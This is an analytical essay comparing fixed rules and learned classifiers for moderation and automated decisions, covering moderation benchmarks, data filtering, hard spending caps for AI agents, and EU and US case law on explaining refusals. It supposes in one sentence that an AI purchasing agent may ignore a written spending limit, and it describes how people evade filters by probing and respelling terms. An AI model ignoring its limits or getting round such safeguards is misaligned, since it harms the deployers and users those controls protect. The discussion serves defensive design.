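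Other commercial moderation services have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) finds that they rely too heavily on the names of groups, so they block harmless messages and miss hateful ones that avoid those names. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that large language models moderate openly unsafe text well, but that their performance also collapses when harmful language is implicit. Still, Shukla and colleagues found that language models did better than AutoMod when they gave the models Twitch's own guidelines and asked whether each comment broke them, so AutoMod's results were well below what learned methods could achieve at the time.

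### Test scores and ordinary traffic

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares three learned classifiers on 600 harmless and 5,761 harmful prompts. They caught between 71% and 77% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 10.3% of the harmless ones. More than 98% of their blocks were correct, but nine out of ten prompts in the test were harmful. If Llama Guard, one of the three, had the same error rates on the invented chat service, it would correctly block about 147 messages and wrongly block about 4,800. Only 3% of its blocks would be correct, a lower share than for the word list in the example.

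*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, gives results much closer to those of the invented classifier. The service caught 88.6% of harmful English messages and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. AI models wrote the test messages, and the service caught 93.6% of the harmful ones from Claude but 67.9% (19 of 28) in a small control set from Qwen. The Qwen set is too small to give a precise figure, but the result suggests that a classifier can become much less accurate when the style of the messages changes.

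*SITO* also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. For messages promoting harmful gambling, the service's risk scores separated harmful cases from harmless ones perfectly, but its recommended action still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases because the cut-off was in the wrong place.

Results on ordinary traffic can be much worse. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) studies the labels that the social network Bluesky attaches to posts, some automatically and some by hand. Of the posts the service labelled as harmful, 83.7% were harmful. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, it had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful ones. Only about half of the "rude" labels were correct, possibly in part because people disagree about what is rude.

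The YouTube experiment by Wang and colleagues remains the most direct comparison of written rules and learned filters. Each participant first labelled 100 comments, so the researchers could test each filter against its maker's labels. Even the filters based on a language model, which did best, often stopped improving within five minutes. Participants had particular trouble conveying finer preferences to the model, and some resorted to writing rule-like instructions.

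### Lists and classifiers together

Adding a word list to a good classifier may achieve little. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from training data. They trained a small classifier and also compiled a list of names that called for extra caution. Using both to flag documents did not consistently work better than using the classifier alone. They suggest that the classifier had already learned to catch much of what the list would.

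The same project shows how learned classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs. A larger language model, which followed written instructions instead of learning from labelled documents, did best on AI-written test documents, scoring 0.96 against the small classifier's 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no errors. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real documents, the filter worked worse than the small classifier alone. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones. OpenAI similarly warns that its Privacy Filter may do worse on languages other than English, uncommon names, and new formats for passwords and access keys.

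A list can still save a lot of computing power. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project to remove text related to biological risks from training data, a list of about 6,000 specialist terms screens over 400 million documents. Documents with two or more of the terms go to a learned classifier, and the rest, about 90%, pass without further review. The whole process adds less than 1% to the computation. The classifier can correct the list's false positives but not its false negatives, because a harmful document with fewer than two of the terms never reaches the classifier.

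### When people know the rule

Discord keeps its ready-made word lists secret because people who know a list can avoid the words on it. Similarly, if people know that a bank examines every payment above a certain amount, they can split a large payment into smaller ones.

But some published rules are hard to game. When Discord's moderators limit how many people a message may mention, a sender who knows the limit can obey it by mentioning fewer people, which is what the moderators wanted. People game a rule by changing the sign of harm it tests for while still doing the harm, and they can't do that when the rule tests for the harm itself. Rules about facts that people cannot alter, such as their age, are also hard to game.

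Secrecy gives only partial protection. Anyone who can send messages and see which ones appear can learn by trial and error what a filter blocks, and this works on learned classifiers too. Shukla and colleagues made small changes to 50 sensitive phrases while keeping their meaning. AutoMod caught all the original phrases, but its recall dropped to 4% for some kinds of change. It still recognised nearly all the altered versions of a few of the most notorious slurs. Developers seem able to protect a control against small changes to a few important terms, but it's much harder to do so for a whole language.

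An opponent generally learns more from probing a list of blocked words than from probing a classifier. Once the opponent finds one of the words, avoiding it works in every later message. A change that gets one message past a classifier may fail in the next, because the classifier also uses the rest of the text. The classifier loses this advantage if it depends mainly on a few words, as AutoMod seems to.

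### Readable models and the price of interpretability

The evidence so far concerns text. Rudin finds that on carefully prepared structured data, complex models such as neural networks often do not differ significantly in accuracy from much simpler ones, such as short lists of rules. Rudin also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, an American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

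Readable models can end up more accurate because people can see what is wrong with them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions, and trying again. Simple models also leave less room for mistakes in use. COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, requires so many factors that if clerks mistype 1% of them, well over half of all forms will contain at least one error.

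Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, offer a way to calculate what a deployer gives up by insisting on a readable model. They build models in small steps, each of which a person can easily follow, such as adding one factor to a formula or one question to a decision tree. For a model *m*, let *L(m)* be the smallest number of steps that leads to it, and let *c(m)* be its error. The deployer sets a limit *ℓ* on the number of steps and looks for the most accurate model within it:

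minimise *c(m)* subject to *L(m)* ≤ *ℓ*

Repeating this for different limits shows how much accuracy each additional step adds. The *price of interpretability* is the extra error the deployer accepts by stopping early.

Their toy example is a formula that estimates a child's age from height and weight. The average squared error is 2.04 with neither factor and 0.25 with both. Height and weight are strongly correlated (0.9), and their figures imply that the best formula using height alone has an error of about 0.42. Height alone therefore provides about nine tenths of the improvement that both factors provide, so leaving out weight loses little accuracy.

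However, the number of steps only partly measures how easy a model is to understand. The two-factor formula subtracts for weight, so it estimates a lower age for the heavier of two equally tall children. Anyone who looked at the weight factor first would be baffled, since heavier children are generally older. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also consider how accurate the model is at each step.

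A fixed rule usually loses more accuracy relative to a learned classifier on free text than on tables, because a single word carries little information and its meaning depends on the words around it. A model with few steps will therefore miss a lot.

Rudin's argument also helps explain why many fixed rules are weak. They are weak because nobody has tested them against data, or because people can easily change what they measure, and not simply because they are fixed and readable. Once an algorithm has found three good rules for predicting rearrest, an official could copy them onto paper and apply them by hand. They would be as readable and predictable as any made-up rule, and they would remain as accurate as COMPAS for as long as the patterns in the data lasted. People also cannot easily game them, because nobody can change their age or erase their past crimes.

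### Hard limits

Some fixed rules are stronger than any classifier because they don't need to recognise harm. A *hard limit* restricts what software or its users can do, whatever their purpose. Examples are a spending cap and a permission that lets a program read files but not delete them.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies and checks each purchase with a classifier that stops 99% of fraudulent ones. If a fraudster makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With enough attempts, the fraudster will almost certainly succeed, and the classifier doesn't limit the amount lost. If the company also caps the agent's total spending at 500 euros a day, it cannot lose more than that per day from such purchases, however persuasive or well disguised the fraud is. The same reasoning applies to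 classifiers that guard AI models against dangerous requests, since users can often try many times.

A cap of 500 euros on each purchase would not prevent a large loss, because the fraudster could make many small purchases. A cap on the daily total would prevent that, unless the fraudster can use several agents or accounts. The company must also enforce the limit outside the agent's control, because the agent may misunderstand or ignore a written instruction not to spend more than 500 euros.

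A hard limit such as a daily spending cap of 500 euros is crude, because it stops an urgent, legitimate purchase of 600 euros but allows a fraudulent one of 400. It therefore works best alongside a classifier that checks purchases below the cap for fraud. Refusals under the cap are also easy to explain. For example, the company can say that the agent had already spent 450 euros that day and the refused purchase would have taken the total above 500. If a company adds such a cap because auditors like clear reasons, the demand for explanations has made its agent safer.

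Many harms cannot be limited with a fixed cap. A chat service can cap the number of messages a new account may send, but a single message can be cruel enough to do serious damage, and some person or system has to understand that message to stop it.

### Conditions under which the premise holds

A fixed rule is most likely to be weaker than a learned classifier when three conditions hold at once. The control has to judge open-ended language, where no short list of words or amounts captures the harm. Attackers gain from getting past the control and can easily try again. The ways of causing harm also change faster than people can update the rules.

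Harassment in a large public chat meets all three conditions. A loan application based on verified income and repayment history may barely meet any of them, in which case a readable scorecard learned from past loans could work as well as an opaque model. Systems that alert banks to suspicious payments fall in between, because their data is largely structured but criminals have strong reasons to learn how the systems work.

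Even when all three conditions hold, how much protection people lose depends on the classifier the deployer would otherwise have used. Choosing a word list could expose people to much more abuse if the alternative is a modern language model that has done well on the deployer's own messages, but they would lose far less protection if the alternative is a filter that mostly reacts to slurs.

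## Due process and courts that required fixed criteria

A deployer can choose the more effective classifier only if the law allows it. Public authorities have less freedom to choose than companies, because courts have long expected them to justify what they do to people. That makes it easy to establish the first premise, that somebody demands reasons, for a school district or a border police force. It is harder to tell whether the courts' demands leave room for a learned classifier. The clearest case of judges preferring criteria set by people comes from the European Union's highest court, which ruled out some machine learning for screening air passengers.

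### What due process asks of a refusal

*Due process* is the principle that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important away from a person. It must notify the person of what it intends to do and why, give them a real chance to answer, and allow an impartial body to review the decision. Each safeguard depends on the others. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. Vredenburgh (2022) notes in *The Right to Explanation* that knowing why an office refused your benefits won't help you overturn the decision if there is no appeals process.

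American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Constitutional due process binds only public bodies, so an American bank or chat service owes people reasons only if some other law or a contract requires it.

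A fixed rule can fail these requirements. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024) describes a case the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2006. Spain had refused entry or a visa to two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens, solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared European database. The database gave no reason for either alert. In effect, Spanish officials applied a fixed rule of refusing anyone with an alert, and they could truthfully explain each refusal in one sentence. The CJEU still held the refusals unlawful because Spain had not checked whether either man posed a genuine and serious threat.

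### Why deployers owe people reasons

Giving people reasons for a decision about their lives treats them as able to understand and respond to it, and Zerilli and colleagues accept that this can be valuable even when nobody appeals. Reasons also help people contest decisions, help authorities find and correct their errors, and restrain power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it.

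Vredenburgh draws on several of these considerations to argue for a right to explanation. The argument starts with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. He cannot influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to them or show that the authorities have made a mistake. Vredenburgh calls these abilities *informed self-advocacy* and argues that people need them wherever an institution they cannot avoid has power over their prospects. An interest this important grounds a right to explanations if they are necessary to protect it and are not too burdensome.

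Vredenburgh shows why explanations are necessary by describing Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was turned down for all of them. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and someone who learns only the score is unlikely to realise that the test may be unfair. Vredenburgh therefore thinks employers should also have to say why they consider the test relevant.

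To limit the burden on deployers, Vredenburgh asks them only for a general description of their rules and the reasons behind them, and for free experts, such as caseworkers, to help people use it. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful a general description can be. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. If somebody earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they claimed benefits, the system would assume an income of 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights and conclude that they had been overclaiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing anything more about their own files. The method was a crude fixed rule that had been hard to challenge because few people knew about it.

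Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures in high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements if people cannot learn how to comply. In other decisions, a complex model could decide while simpler rules explain the result. This proposal is the weakest part of the argument. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, but also that techniques for explaining complex models are inexpensive. SHAP and LIME failed the faithfulness tests described earlier so often that a deployer cannot assume an inexpensive explanation is true.

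Critics doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Buijsman traces one line of criticism to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right outcome often enough. On this view, an accurate classifier needs no further defence. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or badly targeted.

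Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge self-advocacy as a basis for the right to an explanation. They argue that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. When nobody can list the right criteria in advance, they argue, demanding such explanations makes decisions less accurate, whether a human or an AI decides. This objection resembles the worry about substitution, since the duty to explain would itself lower the quality of decisions. But Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness or trust can justify a demand for full explanations in particular cases. Their argument therefore does little to exempt public authorities from explaining themselves, since they must show that their decisions are lawful.

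### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Human officials also decide for reasons nobody can see. Zerilli and colleagues cite a researcher who says human loan decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent respectable reasons afterwards. Yet courts judge officials by the reasons they state. Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think a machine should have to meet only the standard that officials do.

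That standard uses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, in which we explain a system's behaviour as if the system had beliefs and goals. An example is "the bank's system refused the loan because it believed the applicant was heavily in debt." This explanation doesn't mention the model's weights and layers, just as a judge's written opinion doesn't mention the judge's neurons.

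Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated the wrong angle, and the aircraft's automatic system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and acted on that belief. This explanation omits the design fault that investigators needed to find, the system's heavy reliance on a single sensor.

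Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard than people. Engineers can often examine an algorithm's design far more closely than anyone can examine a brain, and they can change it, which makes them more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh allow exceptions because a strict standard might prevent a powerful but opaque model from enabling a breakthrough. *The Psychologist* reports a stronger warning from researchers that holding accurate algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people could harm society. The magazine rightly adds that somebody first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

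The two sides mostly have different audiences in mind, so a law could reasonably give the refused person an ordinary statement of reasons and give auditors access to the design. An article in Verfassungsblog's debate on the rule of law and the rule of the algorithm recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation for decisions that officials make with the help of AI. The agency then remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language. The agency also has less reason to replace a classifier with a fixed rule than if it had to explain the model's inner workings.

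### Models that change themselves and models that stay frozen

Courts have objected most firmly to models that keep learning from new results while in use. Developers stop a *frozen* model's learning before it is used, so it treats identical cases identically until someone installs a new version.

Suppose a border police force gives passengers two points for booking late and one for paying in cash, and flags anyone with three points. On Monday it flags a passenger who did both. If the system keeps learning and officers clear several late bookers that day, it might lower the weight for late booking to 1.5. An identical passenger on Tuesday would then score 2.5 and not be flagged. If nobody recorded Monday's weights, a court cannot reconstruct why the police flagged the first passenger. A frozen model would keep the weights at two and one until an official approved a change.

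A system's opacity is separate from whether it changes. The two-factor score is easy to read even when it changes every day, and a large neural network can remain opaque after developers freeze it. A frozen classifier is as consistent as a fixed rule, even though it learned its weights from data.

A frozen model cannot adapt to new data, and Gerards (2023) notes in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* that such a model would quickly lose its relevance. A deployer can reduce this problem by regularly training a new version, testing it and having somebody approve it before use, but people who adapt quickly will still have some time to exploit the old one.

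### Air passengers and "pre-determined criteria"

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data to a police unit in each member state. The units look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime by comparing passengers with databases of wanted people and by applying "pre-determined criteria". Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who would meet such criteria by flying on a route that drug traffickers often use, buying the ticket at the last moment and paying in cash. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU.

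In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held in paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" excludes artificial intelligence in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The directive's wording supports this, since criteria are not determined in advance if the system can change them later.

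In paragraph 195, the judges added that opacity might make it "impossible to understand the reason" why a program had flagged somebody. Officers could not then meaningfully review the match, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to show that the system discriminated. Unlike the first argument, this one also applies to a frozen model if nobody can explain its results.

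Human review showed that at least five out of six people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The CJEU did not consider the system useless, because it had identified some dangerous passengers, but said that its suitability depended essentially on people checking the matches. Officers must review each match individually, and no authority may make a decision that significantly affects a passenger based only on the automated result.

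These figures do not show that learned classifiers would have done worse. They combine database matches with matches from pre-determined criteria, so they do not show how accurate the criteria were. They also omit the dangerous passengers the system missed. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, considers it nearly certain that a system searching millions of travellers for a few criminals will produce an extremely high share of false matches. A learned classifier would face the same problem.

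Police units must review the criteria regularly and update them as circumstances change, partly to reduce false matches. They must also keep records of the processing so that others can check whether it was lawful.

The CJEU also set out a way to give reasons without helping people evade the system. Authorities must make sure that a passenger can understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but they need not reveal the criteria at that stage. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), if the passenger goes to court, the judges and, unless state security is at risk, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them.

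### Whether criteria set by people are better

Gerards agrees with the CJEU about the dangers of machine learning. Training data may reflect existing prejudice, and a model can discriminate through harmless-looking factors, such as the distance between a passenger's home and the airport. The judges suggested that authorities could rely on their own findings and experience of how suspects behave when they travel, but Gerards doubts that turning to people solves the problem. Officers also think in stereotypes, so relying on them may replace one risk of discrimination with another. Gerards finds it far from obvious that profiling by people would produce fewer errors or be more transparent.

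The objection seems right about accuracy, since the judgment does not compare human criteria with learned ones. Written criteria have an advantage in court, where a judge can read a rule that singles out last-minute tickets bought with cash and ask what evidence supports it. Similar reasoning inside a neural network could go unnoticed. But a rule about cash payments might mostly affect one ethnic group without mentioning ethnicity, and a court could not discover this by reading the rule. It would need figures on whom the police had flagged, as it would for a learned classifier.

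Gerards therefore trusts the procedural safeguards more: clear standards for the officers who review matches, good records, and access for courts and supervisors. Gerards would also have liked the CJEU to allow machine learning only if developers built protection against discrimination into the training and had ways to detect discriminatory results. Such a rule would have regulated learned models through testing, without necessarily excluding them.

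### France requires control over changes

The French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, had considered self-learning algorithms four years earlier, in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. The law under review let public authorities take more decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. The Council upheld this part of the law because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as one concerning national defence, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People can also appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm.

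The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to their case. It concluded that the authority may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A frozen classifier satisfies the condition about changes, and so does a model that learns continuously, if an official approves each revision before it is used. The duty to explain is harder to meet. A short scorecard learned from data would meet it, but an authority using a large neural network would have to show that its explanation of each decision was faithful, and a list of estimated factor weights might not be detailed enough. The restriction covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm, so an authority can still use an opaque classifier to help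 an official, provided that the official really makes the decision.

### Houston's teachers could not check their scores

The Houston case of 2017 concerned EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. EVAAS was not a self-learning system. The city's school district used it to rate teachers and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept the software a trade secret, and the teachers' union argued in federal court that its members could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to check.

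In May 2017 the court allowed the due process claim to go to trial. Under earlier case law, a teacher facing dismissal was entitled to know the cause in enough detail to show any error. The court found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score, and the district admitted it would not promptly correct one. Because the model calculated the scores together, correcting one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

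The union had also argued that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone, but the court held that the district could rationally use it even if it was imprecise. Due process therefore gave the teachers a claim to check the calculation but did not guarantee that the district used a good measure. The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores as long as the scores remained unverified.

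A frozen, documented classifier might well have survived this claim if the teachers could have checked their data and had an independent expert rerun the calculation. A fixed rule would have failed if it had been equally secret, because teachers dismissed for class scores below a certain average would have been just as unable to find a mistake if the district refused to reveal the average or the data.

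### How much these courts require fixed rules

The table applies the three decisions to four kinds of control. Except for those on self-changing models, its entries are inferences from the courts' reasoning, because none of the courts tested a frozen classifier like the one described here.

| Control | EU passenger screening | French decisions made solely by algorithm | Houston dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
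| A model that changes itself without human review | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not considered |
| A frozen model whose results nobody can explain | Probably not allowed | Probably not allowed | Possibly allowed, if teachers can have their scores recalculated |
| A frozen, readable and documented model | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A fixed rule hidden from both the person and the court | Not allowed | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |

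The least certain entry is a frozen, readable model for passenger screening. The CJEU put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", so a cautious lawyer might read this as excluding every learned model. Thönnes, who had worked for an organisation pursuing a similar case against the directive, considers that too broad. He reads the judgment as excluding systems that change their criteria without human involvement, systems too opaque for an effective remedy, or both. That may cover most of the AI available in 2022, but Thönnes warned that security agencies could get around it by choosing the right kind of AI. Gerards also finds the passage ambiguous, and thinks it allows machine learning for setting criteria only under very strict conditions.

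The narrower reading fits the text better, because the words after the bracket describe systems that change without human review. On that reading, none of the three decisions requires a rule written by hand, and only the passenger ruling comes close to requiring fixed rules. All three require that someone outside the authority be able to check the result, and the two European decisions also require human control over changes.

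Authorities could still be more cautious than the courts require. A police unit unsure whether a learned scorecard is lawful can avoid the question by writing the criteria itself. It would then be replacing a learned model with rules because of legal uncertainty as much as the difficulty of explaining the model's decisions. The judgment does not show that this happened. The directive had required pre-determined criteria from the beginning, so there may have been no learned classifier to abandon.

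Later rulings also point towards controls rather than a general ban. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. The court reasoned that self-learning software can make such analysis more intrusive and so requires tighter legal limits, but it did not prohibit the software. The CJEU's 2023 and 2025 rulings on credit scoring interpret data protection law and do not forbid learned models.

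The most direct example comes from France, where in May 2023 the Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing a trial of AI video surveillance at large events, including the 2024 Olympic Games. Software trained to recognise situations such as abandoned luggage could alert security staff, who then decided what to do. The Council accepted this partly because people would keep control over how the software was developed, used and changed.

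## Data protection law and the EU AI Act

Constitutional due process mostly protects people against public authorities. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also gives people rights against banks, phone companies and other private firms that use their personal data. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation for certain uses of AI. The GDPR covers automated decisions whatever technique the deployer uses, but the AI Act doesn't cover most systems that follow fixed rules, which gives deployers a second reason to prefer such systems.

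### Who has made the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A deployer may use software this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

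Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency and then decide for themselves, so it was unclear whether anyone had made an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after Germany's main credit agency, settled the question. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* adds that she had wanted 5,000 euros and that SCHUFA held no record of payment problems. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

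The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

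By the same reasoning, a deployer probably cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. It is less clear how serious a refusal must be for Article 22 to apply. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that an Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covers an online shop that automatically refuses to let a customer pay later.

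### Handing over the algorithm is not enough

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When CK asked why, the agency gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

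An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would be given the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that the GDPR requires a deployer to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The deployer does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it must still give an explanation even if the system is complex.

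The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of a credit profile that shows how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the deployer of an opaque classifier can also give. The ruling therefore weakens the claim that a duty to give reasons forces deployers to use fixed rules. A deployer using a fixed rule with hundreds of conditions could even fail to meet that duty by simply sending the person all of them.

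But an explanation that merely sounds reasonable is unlikely to satisfy the words "actually applied". CK's case shows why, since the explanation she received did not match the rating that lost her the contract. A deployer that relies on post-hoc methods such as SHAP or LIME risks giving people a false explanation, so a fixed rule keeps part of its advantage over a learned one.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. If a deployer believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in such cases. Judges can examine a control without disclosing it to people who might want to evade it, as they can with the criteria for screening air passengers.

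In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden applied both judgments to OQ's case. According to PPC Land, it held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain why they help predict repayment, and show how changes would affect the result. This is much more than a general description of credit scoring, but SCHUFA may keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret and does not have to replace its model. The court allowed the parties to appeal.

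### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. The annex also lists critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but the right does not apply to those systems. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant ones, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

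Many refusals fall outside Annex III. It does not include a chatbot's refusal to answer a question or ordinary content moderation, for which the Digital Services Act has its own duty to give reasons. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose bank locks a card because of such a system has no claim under Article 86.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a caseworker refuses someone a rent grant after reading a model's estimate that they are unlikely to lose their home. The caseworker might explain that the estimate counted heavily and that the applicant's small rent arrears were the main reason for the refusal. The wording does not appear to require a readable model. Of the six kinds of answer compared earlier, the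 required explanation is closest to naming the main factors, which a deployer can estimate for an opaque classifier.

Article 86 adds most to existing rights when a person makes the final decision, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people will usually rely on the GDPR for fully automated decisions.

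Courts have had little opportunity to clarify the article. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian dispute over automatically generated phone bills. The Bulgarian court asked the CJEU whether a consumer could demand the algorithm and whether judges could order the company to disclose its source code. The CJEU rejected a further reference involving the same parties, *YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that source code alone would not be a clear and meaningful explanation.

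### What the provider must tell the deployer

In OQ's case, the CJEU placed the duty to explain on the agency that knew how it had calculated the score. Article 86 of the Act places that duty on the deployer, who may have bought the system from another company and be unable to see how it works. Article 13 is meant to solve this problem. It requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its results.

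The provider must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its results. The words "where applicable" weaken the second requirement, so a deployer could know how accurate the system is overall and still be unable to tell an applicant what decided their case. The deployer may find it easier to write its own rule than to negotiate with the provider for better explanations.

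Article 15 of the AI Act, however, limits how far a provider can simplify a model to make it easier to understand. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and to resist attempts to manipulate their results. A provider that simplified a model until it missed too many cases could breach this duty, even if everybody understood the model. But the required level is only "appropriate", not the best available, so a provider can sell a readable model that meets it even if an opaque one would be more accurate.

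A newer part of the Act comes closer to requiring a particular result. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Providers of general-purpose image generators must take reasonable measures if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material. According to the regulation's introductory text, adequate measures match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, including when users foreseeably try to get around them.

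A provider that relied only on a word list would struggle to meet that standard if users could get around it by respelling a few terms. Replacing a learned filter with the list would not take the provider outside the Act, because the image generator is itself an AI system.

### Fixed rules outside the Act

A bank or benefits office that replaces a learned model with fixed rules can take its system outside the EU AI Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, this definition should not cover systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This *scope exemption* leaves fixed rules outside duties that apply to learned models. American guidance for banks contains a similar exemption.

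A deployer may choose a fixed rule because its refusals are easier to explain. The Act's exemption for fixed rules creates a different incentive, because using one frees the deployer from both the Act's duty to explain refusals and its accuracy requirement. A refused applicant could therefore face a weaker control and have a weaker right to learn why it refused them.

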